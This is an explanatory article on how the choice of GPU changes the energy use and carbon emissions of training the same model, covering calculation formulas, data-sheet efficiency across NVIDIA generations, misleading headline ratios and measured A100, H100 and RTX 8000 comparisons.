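# How the choice of GPU changes the energy and carbon cost of training the same model

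## How a training run becomes kilowatt-hours and CO2

Training a neural network means computing its parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that turn an input into an output. Most of this computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. GPUs suit neural networks because training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. The electricity a training run uses depends on the model, the data and the chip, and the same network can take several times as much electricity on one processor as on another. The resulting emissions depend on how power stations generated that electricity and on what it took to manufacture the hardware.

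A training run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The GPU computes the model's output for each example in a batch (the forward pass), works out how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. Throughout the cycle, the chip moves numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, and in a large run it also exchanges results with other GPUs. The arithmetic units do no useful work while they wait for data.

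### What counts as the same training run

Comparing two GPUs makes sense only if both train the same architecture on the same data to the same final quality. Without the quality requirement, a system could look efficient by training a worse model. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* that the accuracy lost by using less precise numbers may appear only after many epochs, or passes through the data. MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test for training, therefore measures how long a model takes to reach a set quality. For the language model Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* gives a target of 5.6 in log perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In MLPerf's "closed" division, every entrant must train the same model.

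Training the same model to the same accuracy can take different amounts of arithmetic. Larger batches keep many GPUs busy, but the model may learn less from each example. In an early MLPerf round, the image classifier ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs with batches of 4,000 images and more than 80 with batches of 16,000, which Mattson and colleagues put at 30% more computation for the same accuracy. The amount also varies by chance, because training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order. MLPerf averages several runs after dropping the fastest and the slowest, but MLCommons still puts the remaining noise at roughly ±2.5% for image tasks and ±5% for the others. A 3% difference between single runs on two GPUs is therefore little evidence of a real difference between them.

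The size of the cluster also affects how much GPU time a training run uses. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave describes training DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, to the benchmark's target on Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. It took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. That is about 189, 211 and 276 GPU-hours, so the largest cluster used 46% more GPU time than the smallest. Its energy use may not have risen by as much, since GPUs tend to draw less power while they wait for one another. Still, comparing one GPU model in a small cluster with another in a large one would mix the effect of the chip with the effect of cluster size.

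### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, usually measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh is 1,000 watts used for one hour. If an older GPU draws 300 watts and needs 100 hours for a job, it uses 30 kWh. If a newer GPU draws 700 watts but finishes the job in 30 hours, it uses 21 kWh, which is 30% less energy despite more than twice the power. If the newer GPU needed 50 hours, it would use 35 kWh, more than the older one. The two would use the same energy if the newer GPU took about 43 hours, because it would then be about 2.3 times as fast and draw about 2.3 times the power.

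Google trains models on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the second version of the TPU draws 221 watts on average and the third 283, each over a different set of models. But the third version trained the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model from 2017, in 0.44 days, compared with 0.81 on the second, and cut the energy by a factor of about 1.4.

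Engineers express the same relation as performance per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so operations per second divided by watts equals operations per joule. Rated power alone is therefore not enough to determine which GPU uses less energy for a job.

### The equation, factor by factor

The calculation starts with the work to be done. An operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each example, and the backward pass takes twice as many again. For language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), this gives a rule of thumb:

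operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those active parameters count.

A chip's peak throughput is the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format, according to its data sheet. No training run reaches this peak. The share of it that a run uses for required operations is called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines as tokens per second times the operations each token requires, divided by peak throughput. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later.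 This repeated arithmetic takes time and electricity, but it does not count towards MFU, and the European Commission also leaves it out of its operation counts.

Large training runs usually reach 30–50% of their GPUs' peak throughput, according to Epoch AI, but runs on recent hardware can fall below that range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training phase of a language model on Nvidia's B300 GPUs, measured against a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second per GPU. Slow warm-ups after restarts lowered the average to 18%, so the same work took about a sixth more GPU time.

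Dividing the work by the speed gives the time, and an hour has 3,600 seconds:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak throughput × MFU × 3,600)

One GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, so the figure covers the whole cluster. The next step turns it into energy:

energy = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × PUE

Average power should include the GPU's share of the power drawn by its node, the server with its processors, memory, network cards and fans. It should be measured where a measurement exists, because the data sheet gives only rated power (TDP), the sustained power that the chip's design allows for.

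Without measurements, analysts have to assume how power varies with utilisation, and that assumption can hide much of the difference between GPUs. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated training emissions for 5,227 openly available models, most of which came with little information about their hardware. Its formula multiplies both rated power and throughput by the same utilisation factor. The factor cancels, so energy per operation equals rated power divided by throughput, regardless of how well the run used the chip. (A separate allowance for lost time partly corrects for this.) The shortcut is reasonable for thousands of poorly documented models, but it assumes that a GPU running at one third of its peak throughput draws one third of its rated power. Patterson and colleagues measured a much higher draw. When Nvidia's P100 GPU trained the Transformer at 6.7 trillion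 operations per second, 35% of its peak, each chip and its share of the server drew 296 watts, compared with a rated power of 300 watts for the chip alone. The equation therefore needs separate terms for MFU and average power.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the electricity a data centre uses beyond computing. It is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so at a PUE of 1.1, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.1 kWh for cooling and power conversion. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the Transformer run on the same eight P100s would use 316 kWh in an average US data centre, with a PUE of 1.59, and 221 kWh in Google's Iowa data centre, with a PUE of 1.11.

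Carbon intensity then converts energy into operational emissions, those from the electricity the hardware uses while it runs:

operational emissions = energy × carbon intensity

The carbon intensity of electricity is measured in grams or kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, a unit that counts methane and other greenhouse gases along with carbon dioxide. It can affect a training run's emissions more than any other factor. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) compares GPT-3 and BLOOM, two language models of almost equal size. Including data-centre overhead, training emitted 552 tonnes for GPT-3 and 30 tonnes for BLOOM. GPT-3's electricity had a carbon intensity of 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, 7.5 times BLOOM's 57. The difference in energy use accounts for the remaining factor of only about 2.5.

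Manufacturing comes last. Embodied emissions arise from extracting materials for the hardware and from making, transporting and disposing of it. A single run should carry only part of them, in proportion to the time it occupies the hardware:

embodied share = embodied emissions per GPU × GPU-hours of the run ÷ lifetime hours of one GPU

"Lifetime hours" can mean all the hours in a GPU's life or only the hours it is busy. If a GPU is idle for half its life, counting only the busy hours doubles the embodied emissions assigned to each run. A run's total emissions are its operational emissions plus its share of the embodied emissions.

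The table below shows the operational part of the calculation for the 3.8-billion-parameter model on two imaginary GPUs. The older GPU's peak and MFU are the round figures the European Commission assumes in an example with Nvidia's A100; the other chip figures are purely illustrative. One megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh.

| | Older GPU | Newer GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput (trillion operations per second) | 300 | 1,000 |
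| MFU | 50% | 40% |
| GPU-hours | 139,000 | 52,000 |
| Average power per GPU, with node share | 600 W | 1,100 W |
| Energy at a PUE of 1.1 | 92 MWh | 63 MWh |
| Operational emissions at 429 g per kWh | 39 tonnes | 27 tonnes |

The newer GPU has 1.8 times the peak throughput per watt, but its lower MFU reduces its actual efficiency advantage to about 1.45 times. At an MFU of 50%, it would have needed only 50 MWh. On the grid used to train BLOOM, the newer GPU would still cut emissions by 31%, but the saving would be 1.6 tonnes of CO2 instead of 12.

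The choice of GPU acts on these factors in different ways:

| Factor | Effect of the GPU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | Direct | A property of the chip |
| GPU power | Direct | A property of the chip, though the workload and power settings also move it |
| MFU | Indirect | Memory, software and network limit how much of the peak a job reaches |
| Node share | Indirect | Each GPU comes with its own server design, and a faster GPU occupies the server for less time |
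| PUE | Indirect | Hotter, denser chips may need a different cooling system |
| Embodied share | Indirect | Manufacturing differs between chips, and so do the hours the run takes |
| Operations | None | The model and data fix them, as long as batch size and number format do not change how fast the model learns |
| Carbon intensity | None | It depends on where and when the run takes place |

### Where the question came from

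Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) published the first carbon estimates for training in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language models for up to a day each, mostly on a single Nvidia Titan X, and sampled the power draw of the GPU and the server's processor. They took the length of a full run from the original papers. Using a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the US grid, they estimated that training the larger Transformer used 201 kWh and emitted 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2.

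That is well below the 316 kWh that Patterson and colleagues later calculated for the same model on the same eight P100s, over the same 84 hours and with nearly the same PUE. The results differ because Strubell and colleagues used about 189 watts per GPU, including processor and memory, while the later measurement of the whole system was 296 watts per GPU. An error of that size could easily reverse a comparison between two GPUs.

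Their best-known estimate, by contrast, was too high: they put an automated search for a better Transformer design at 284 tonnes of CO2, which Patterson and colleagues found to be 88 times the actual figure. The researchers who ran the search had tested candidate designs on a small substitute task instead of the full one, and had used Google's more efficient chips and data centers.

In *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019), Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues released an online calculator that takes the type of GPU, the hours of training and the location as inputs. They named the "make and model of hardware" as one cause of emissions and ranked chips by peak throughput per watt of rated power. They acknowledged in a footnote that measurements would be more accurate.

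Patterson and colleagues then listed the processor as one of four levers, along with the model, the data centre and the energy mix. Moving the Transformer run from eight P100s to eight second-version TPUs in the same data centre cut its energy use from 221 kWh to 40 kWh. The TPUs were 4.3 times as fast and also drew less power. A year later, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) estimated that processors designed for machine learning usually improve performance per watt by a factor of two to five. That is less than the factor of five to ten it gave for a cleaner location.

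The 2021 paper also compared data sheets with measurements. According to the data sheets, Nvidia's V100 GPU delivered 1.5 times the performance per watt of the third-version TPU. In measured training runs of large language models, the TPU delivered twice the V100's performance per watt, although the chips were training different models.

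## What data sheets predict across GPU generations

Dividing a GPU's peak throughput by its rated power gives the operations per joule that its data sheet implies. Every data-centre GPU has a published peak, but researchers have measured training energy on only a few, so most comparisons between generations start from this ratio. By this measure, NVIDIA's GPUs became about 32 times as efficient between 2016 and 2024. The step from the P100 to the V100 alone improved efficiency nearly sixfold.

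The table lists peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic. For NVIDIA's older chips, it uses the SXM versions, which are mounted directly on a server's GPU board instead of plugging in as cards.

| GPU | Year | Rated power (W) | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 21 | 16 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 0.42 |
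| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 989 | 80 | 1.41 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 750 | 1,307 | 192 | 1.74 |
| H200 | 2024 | 700 | 989 | 141 | 1.41 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 180 | 2.25 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 | 4,000 | 288 | 1.7–2.2 |

The first three rows follow the data sheets from NVIDIA (2016), NVIDIA (2019) and NVIDIA (2021). For the H100, NVIDIA publishes only a "sparse" peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is twice the dense peak. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* gives both values for the H200, which has the same arithmetic units. For the B200, NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a product carbon footprint, lists a sparse peak of 36,000 trillion operations per second for a board of eight GPUs. This equals 4,500 trillion per GPU, or 2,250 trillion after halving to get the dense peak. Lockwood's reference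 notes on the chip give the same dense figure.

The Rubin row is the least certain. NVIDIA says the chip is in full production and publishes its peak performance, but gives no wattage for a single GPU. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a cloud provider's page, lists 2,300 watts, while AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weaker source, lists one mode at about 1,800 watts and another at 2,300. NVIDIA also says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the site's other equipment. If every GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would remain for processors, networking and cooling, so NVIDIA presumably expects the GPUs to draw well below 2,300. At either 1,800 or 2,300 watts, Rubin does no more 16-bit work per joule than the B200.

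The ratio of peak throughput to rated power can also mislead because a chip may not reach both limits at once. NVIDIA sells the A100 as a plug-in card rated at 250 or 300 watts and as an SXM module rated at 400 watts, and lists the same peak of 312 trillion operations per second for all of them. On paper, the 250-watt card is therefore 60% more efficient than the module. But NVIDIA bases these peaks on the GPU's boost clock, the highest speed it reaches when power and temperature allow, and a 250-watt card has less power available to hold that speed under a heavy load.

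### A job of 10²² operations

Suppose a training run needs 10²² operations, about a seventh of the work for the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the previous section. Assume that every GPU reaches an MFU of 40% and draws exactly its rated power, and ignore energy used outside the GPU. A V100 performs 50 trillion useful operations per second (40% of 125 trillion), so the job takes 200 million GPU-seconds, or about 55,600 GPU-hours. At the V100's rated 300 watts, the job uses about 16,700 kWh.

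| GPU | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 328,000 | 98,000 |
| V100 | 55,600 | 16,700 |
| A100 | 22,300 | 8,900 |
| H100 or H200 | 7,000 | 4,900 |
| AMD MI300X | 5,300 | 4,000 |
| B200 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Rubin | 1,700 | 3,100–4,000 |

From the V100 to the B200, GPU time falls by a factor of 18, but rated power more than triples, so energy falls by a factor of 5.4. The energy savings from one generation to the next have shrunk a little, from 47% between the V100 and A100 to 45% between the A100 and H100 and 37% between the H100 and B200.

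The chosen MFU does not affect the ratios between GPUs as long as it is the same for every GPU. This is a strong assumption, because a faster chip is harder to keep supplied with data. If the H100 stayed at 40% MFU, the B200 would lose its whole advantage once its own MFU fell to 25%. An MFU that low is quite possible, since the Beam training run mentioned earlier reached 21% on the closely related B300.

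### Where the gains come from

The V100's 16-bit peak is 5.9 times the P100's at the same rated power, mostly because the V100 has 640 tensor cores and the P100 has none. Tensor cores are units that only multiply small blocks of numbers. An ordinary arithmetic unit has to fetch an instruction and its inputs for each calculation, and the fetching can use more energy than the arithmetic. A tensor core performs many multiplications and additions on one instruction and uses each input several times. The A100's 16-bit peak is 78 trillion operations per second without its tensor cores and 312 trillion with them.

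Smaller transistors use less energy because each switch from 0 to 1 takes energy roughly proportional to the circuit's capacitance times the square of its voltage, and a smaller transistor has less capacitance and can often run at a lower voltage. Makin and Maliakkal (2025), in *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design*, credit part of the H100's efficiency to its 4-nanometre manufacturing process, compared with 7 nanometres for the A100. Smaller transistors also let designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip, but the extra units increase power as well as speed. According to NVIDIA, each of the H100's processing blocks does twice as much tensor arithmetic per clock cycle as an A100 block in the same number format. The whole chip is 3.2 times as fast, so the remaining factor of 1.6 comes from having more blocks and running them at a higher clock speed. Both changes draw more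 power, which is one reason the H100's power rating is 75% higher than the A100's.

The B200 gained less from improved transistors than the H100 did, because NVIDIA made it on a refined version of the H100's process. It joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Its peak throughput is 2.3 times the H100's, at 1.4 times the rated power.

Smaller number formats save energy because multiplying short numbers takes fewer transistors, and storing and moving them takes less memory and bandwidth. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The A100 fits this rule exactly, with 156 trillion operations per second in its shortened 32-bit format, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from smaller formats have already been made, since common formats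 have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Rubin's design depends heavily on these formats. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts Rubin's dense 8-bit and 4-bit peaks at about 3.5 times those of the GB200, a product that combines B200 GPUs with NVIDIA's own processors, but its 16-bit peak at only about 1.6 times. At 2,300 watts, Rubin would perform 7.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, compared with 4.5 trillion for the B200. On these figures, a developer who can train in 8-bit numbers would get about 70% more work per joule from the newest generation, but one who needs 16-bit throughout would get no improvement. The section on software and number formats discusses how far training can move to the smaller formats.

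The remaining gains come from moving data less, or over shorter distances. Fetching a bit from a GPU's main memory often takes about ten times as much energy as computing with it on the chip, according to Makin and Maliakkal. The P100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor, and later chips added faster memory and faster links between GPUs. Peak throughput does not measure these improvements. The H200 has the same peak throughput and power rating as the H100, but 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. The calculation above therefore gives both GPUs the same energy use, although a job that often waits for memory should finish sooner on the H200.

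### The yearly trend

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the usual source for the long-run trend, found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. It listed the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, as in the table above. The most efficient chip it listed was Meta's in-house MTIA, which is not a GPU, at up to 2.1 trillion.

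Epoch AI's newer overview, updated in November 2026, repeats the figure of 40% annual growth but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of about 29% a year. The overview also puts the B200 of 2024 at roughly three times the A100 of 2020 in computation per watt. That is growth of about 32% a year, which is closer to 29% than to 40%.

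The data sheets also support a rate below 40% when the comparison starts after tensor cores were introduced. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit operations per joule grew by about 27% a year. Starting one generation earlier, with the P100, doubles the rate to 54% because it includes the one-time gain from adding tensor cores. For someone replacing a recent NVIDIA GPU, 25–30% a year is a better guide to past progress than 40%, and the rate of improvement in Rubin's 16-bit figures is lower still.

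### How headline ratios mislead

Manufacturers usually advertise much larger gains than these. The table sets NVIDIA's headline figures beside the ratio of dense 16-bit operations per joule.

| Newer and older GPU | Headline | Basis of the headline | Dense 16-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and P100 | 12× | Peak speed for training | 5.9× |
| A100 and V100 | 20× | Peak speed for training | 1.9× |
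| H100 and A100 | 4× | Projected speed of training GPT-3, with 8-bit arithmetic | 1.8× |
| B200 and H100 | 15× | Energy for running a finished model | 1.6× |
| Rubin and Blackwell (the B200's generation) | 10× | Output per megawatt when running a finished model | 0.8–1.0× |

The two oldest claims appear to compare peaks in different number formats. The V100's tensor peak is 12 times the P100's 32-bit peak, but only about six times its 16-bit peak. The A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second is 20 times the V100's 32-bit peak, but only 2.5 times its 16-bit tensor peak. The larger ratio is fair for a developer who moves from 32-bit training on the old chip to tensor cores on the new one, but much of the A100's 20-fold gain was already available from the V100's tensor cores.

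Data sheets can also mislead by listing peak speeds that assume sparse matrices. Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip part of the work when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, which doubles peak speed. According to NVIDIA's A100 data sheet, this feature "more readily benefits AI inference", meaning the use of finished models. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so the doubled figure does not apply. Comparing the A100's dense peak of 312 teraflops with the 1,979 teraflops on the H100's product page suggests a 6.3-fold increase in speed, twice the actual increase in dense peak speed.

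Mixing sparse and dense figures can also make a newer chip look slower. NVIDIA publishes a dense 16-bit peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin, which is lower than the B200's sparse peak of 4,500 trillion, even though Rubin's dense peak is 1.8 times the B200's. News reports also mix the two. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 16-bit peaks of 2,250 trillion for the B200 and 5,000 trillion for the B300. The B300 figure is almost certainly sparse, since the Beam report used 2,250 trillion for the B300.

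The largest efficiency claims are for running models and are a poor guide to training. NVIDIA (2025) advertises 25 times the energy efficiency of the H100 for its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. According to the footnote, this is a projection for real-time use of a language model with 1.8 trillion parameters, comparing one liquid-cooled rack with 65 racks of air-cooled H100s. A model answering users in real time produces text one token at a time and spends much of that time reading parameters from memory, so it gains a great deal from faster memory, faster links and 4-bit numbers. Training processes many tokens together and depends more on arithmetic speed. In NVIDIA's comparison of eight-GPU boards, the B200 board has 2.3 times the H100 board's 16-bit throughput, but up to 15 times its energy efficiency for running models.

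NVIDIA makes one claim about training for Rubin, projecting that it needs a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 to train a model with 10 trillion parameters in one month. Since the time is fixed, the GPUs' energy use depends only on their number and the power each one draws. If a Blackwell GPU draws 1,200 watts, as Tom's Hardware lists, and a Rubin GPU draws 2,300, the Rubin GPUs would use about 48% as much energy, rather than 25%, because each one draws more power.

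By the 16-bit figures, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 and has 1.75 times the rated power, so its performance per watt is 1.8 times as high. These figures do not support the threefold gain that Makin and Maliakkal repeat. In the 10²² example, a threefold gain would put the H100 at about 3,000 kWh instead of 4,900.

Several comparisons give a number near three. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 before dividing by power. Comparing 8-bit work on the H100 with 16-bit work on the A100 gives 3.6 times the operations per joule, and Makin and Maliakkal mention the 8-bit format as one reason for the gain. The H100 NVL, a plug-in card that can run at 350 watts, has 3.1 times the operations per joule of the 400-watt A100 module, but it is a different kind of product. None of these compares operations per joule for the same arithmetic on equivalent hardware, so 1.8 is the better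 prediction from data sheets.

### Calculators based on rated power

Online calculators such as the one by Lacoste and colleagues also rely on the data sheet, but they use less of it. The formula is

emissions ≈ GPU-hours × rated power × carbon intensity

The 10²² job takes 7,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At 0.7 kilowatts per GPU, that is 4,900 kWh, or 2.1 tonnes of CO2 at GPT-3's carbon intensity of 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. The formula does not use peak throughput. If the hours come from a real run, they already reflect its MFU, including the effects of slow networks and poor software. This makes the method more reliable than a prediction from peak throughput, at least for a finished run.

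The calculator's errors come from using the GPU's rated power. A GPU that waits for data can draw well below its rating, so the calculator overstates the GPU's energy use. But the rating also leaves out the rest of the data centre. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share at about 40%. At that share, the facility uses 2.5 kWh for each kilowatt-hour that reaches a GPU.

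These two errors can cancel by chance. For the Transformer trained on eight P100s, rated power gives 202 kWh for the GPUs alone, while the power that Patterson and colleagues measured gives 199 kWh for the GPUs and their servers together. Neither figure includes the energy used by the building.

Choosing the wrong version of a GPU can matter as much. An entry for an A100 could refer to a version rated at 250, 300 or 400 watts. NVIDIA describes the H100's 700 watts as a configurable maximum, so an operator may have set it lower.

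An error distorts a comparison between two GPUs only if it affects them unequally. Leaving out server power usually does, because the faster GPU occupies the server for less time. If the rest of the server adds 300 watts per GPU, whichever GPU it holds, the 10²² job would take about 15,600 kWh on A100s and 7,000 kWh on H100s. The A100s would then use 2.2 times as much energy as the H100s, rather than 1.8 times, so a calculator that ignores the server would understate the benefit of the newer chip.

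The error is larger when someone uses the calculator to plan a run on a GPU they have not tried. They have no hours to enter, so they may divide the old GPU's hours by the ratio of peak speeds. From A100 to H100, that ratio is 3.2, and the expected energy saving is 45%. If the job is only twice as fast, the saving at rated power is 12%. A short test on the new GPU avoids this error by providing a measured speed. Makin and Maliakkal give an example with Intel's Gaudi2, a specialised training chip rated at 600 watts. Intel reported that it trained ResNet-50 1.9 times as fast as the 400-watt A100, or about 1.3 times the performance per watt.

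## What happened when the same model was trained on different GPUs

Based on their data sheets, an H100 should need 45% less energy than an A100 for the same training run. Researchers have compared several pairs of GPUs by training the same model on both and measuring the electricity used, with very different results. The savings range from a factor of about five to almost nothing, and one recent GPU used more than twice as much energy as its predecessor on one of the models tested.

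### How researchers measure training energy

A wall meter sits between a server and its socket and measures all the electricity the server draws, including what the fans and disks use and what the power supply loses as heat. It cannot separate the GPU's use from the rest of the server's, and it does not include network switches or the building's cooling.

The alternative is the GPU's built-in power sensor, which software can read many times a second. Its readings cover only the GPU board. Programs such as CodeCarbon and perun add figures for the processors and memory but leave out the fans and the power supply's losses.

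The CPUs alone can use a large share of the energy. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when ResNet-50 was trained on a server with four A100s, the two CPUs used 27% of the recorded energy. When only one of the four GPUs was in use, the CPUs' share was 49%, because both stayed on for a much longer run. A GPU sensor would have left out about half of the energy in that case.

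*Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2023) compared CodeCarbon's software readings with those from plug-in wall meters on two servers. The wall readings were about 9% higher than CodeCarbon's on a server with A100s and 5% higher on one with RTX 8000s, an NVIDIA graphics card for workstations. On the A100 server, the gap ranged from 6% to 17% across individual runs. Fans and power-supply losses probably explain much of the gap, so it doesn't measure the sensor's own error. Without a correction, though, the software readings would have overstated the A100 server's advantage over the RTX 8000 server by about 4%.

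The sensors also have errors. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found systematic differences between GPU sensors and calibrated instruments. Random errors average out over a run of many hours, but a sensor that always reads 5% low gives a total that is 5% low. A comparison between two GPUs is reliable only if both sensors are wrong by the same proportion, and the earlier work suggests that the gap between software and wattmeter readings depends on the GPU. A difference of a few percent between two sensor readings is therefore weak evidence that one GPU used less energy. Rated power is still a much worse guide. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on it differed from the measured energy of eight-GPU H100 servers by 27–37% on average.

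Two GPUs of the same type can also differ in power use and speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) examined the training of BERT, a 2018 language model, on 53 servers of a Texas supercomputer and reported variability of about 87% in power and 8% in speed. The slowest GPUs were also slow at training ResNet-50, so the variation in speed was more than chance differences between runs. An experiment with one card of each type cannot separate differences between individual cards from differences between GPU types.

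### FourCastNet on A100s and H100s

Huber and colleagues also trained FourCastNet, a model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, on both A100s and H100s. They used a supercomputer in Karlsruhe whose servers hold four GPUs each. Each training run made 80 passes through the same weather records, with the same batch size. Training took 140 hours and 120.7 kWh on four A100s, and 105 hours and 115.6 kWh on four H100s.

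The H100s were 1.33 times as fast as the A100s. Average power per GPU, calculated by dividing energy by GPU-hours, was 216 watts for the A100 and 274 watts for the H100, or 1.27 times as much. These figures include each GPU's share of the power used by the processors and memory. Because the H100s drew more power, they used only 4% less energy despite being faster.

If the H100s had run at 3.2 times the A100s' speed and 1.75 times their power, as on the data sheets, the run would have taken about 44 hours and used about 67 kWh. But both chips ran far below their rated power. Even with the processors' power included, the A100s drew 54% of NVIDIA's 400-watt rating for the SXM module, and the H100s drew 39% of the corresponding 700-watt rating.

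With more GPUs, the small saving disappeared:

| Number of GPUs | A100 energy (kWh) | H100 energy (kWh) | H100 speed relative to A100 | H100 power relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120.7 | 115.6 | 1.33× | 1.27× |
| 16 | 144.9 | 145.3 | 1.34× | 1.35× |
| 32 | 175.7 | 174.3 | 1.37× | 1.36× |

The 4% saving may not be real either. Huber and colleagues ran most FourCastNet configurations only once, and when they repeated one three times, its energy use varied by about 4%. The A100 figures also include the servers' memory, which they could not measure on the H100 servers. They put memory at less than 4% of the total, and subtracting 4% from the A100 figure leaves 115.9 kWh, almost the same as the H100s' 115.6. The two sets of servers also had different processors, one from Intel and the other from AMD. The experiment therefore found no clear difference in energy, though the H100s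 finished 35 hours sooner.

The H100 might save more energy with a model that keeps its arithmetic units busier than FourCastNet does. The A100s' power draw swung widely during FourCastNet training and kept falling back to a baseline, while the H100s' was steadier. Huber and colleagues suspect that loading the data played a major part in this. Each FourCastNet example contains 20 atmospheric variables for the whole globe, and only four examples fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte A100. If the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, faster arithmetic can shorten only the rest of the run. FourCastNet also used the A100s relatively lightly, drawing 180–240 watts per GPU, compared with 260–320 watts when the same GPUs trained ResNet-50.

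Keeping the batch size equal also limited the H100s. Each had 94 gigabytes of memory and could have held larger batches, which might have used the chip better. But in the A100 experiments, FourCastNet's forecasts got worse as the batch size grew, so a run with larger batches would not have produced the same model.

The number of GPUs mattered far more than their type. Going from four to 32 GPUs raised energy use by 46% on the A100s and 51% on the H100s, although the batch size also doubled, from 16 to 32. Replacing four A100s with 16 H100s would have cut training time by more than three quarters but raised energy use by 20%.

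### BERT on A100s and RTX 8000s

Wang, Na and colleagues found a larger difference when they trained BERT from scratch on two servers, one with four A100s and the other with four RTX 8000s. Each run took a million steps on sequences of 128 tokens, with the same settings. The RTX 8000 server used 270.9 kWh, 1.85 times the A100 server's 146.2 kWh.

Newkirk and colleagues give both servers the same rated power, 1,500 watts, so energy estimates based on rated power would differ only because of training time. The RTX 8000s took 270 hours and the A100s about 202, which gives an estimated energy ratio of 1.34. But the A100 server also drew less power, about 720 watts on average compared with 1,000, so the estimates would leave out nearly half of the energy saving.

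For the same million steps on short sequences, the A100s were 1.85 times as efficient. The ratio falls to about 1.8 if each server gets its own wall-meter correction instead of the average correction that Wang, Na and colleagues applied. Newkirk and colleagues repeat the comparison as 146 against 368 kWh, a ratio of 2.5, but the 368 kWh comes from a different training schedule, in which the last 100,000 steps used sequences of 512 tokens.

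The same two servers gave quite different ratios when they fine-tuned BERT, that is, trained the finished model a little further for a particular task. Each run used one GPU.

| Job | RTX 8000 energy (kWh) | A100 energy (kWh) | Energy ratio | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, four GPUs | 270.9 | 146.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 0.081 | 0.051 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
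| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.151 | 0.062 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Comparing the meaning of two sentences (MNLI) | 0.938 | 0.356 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
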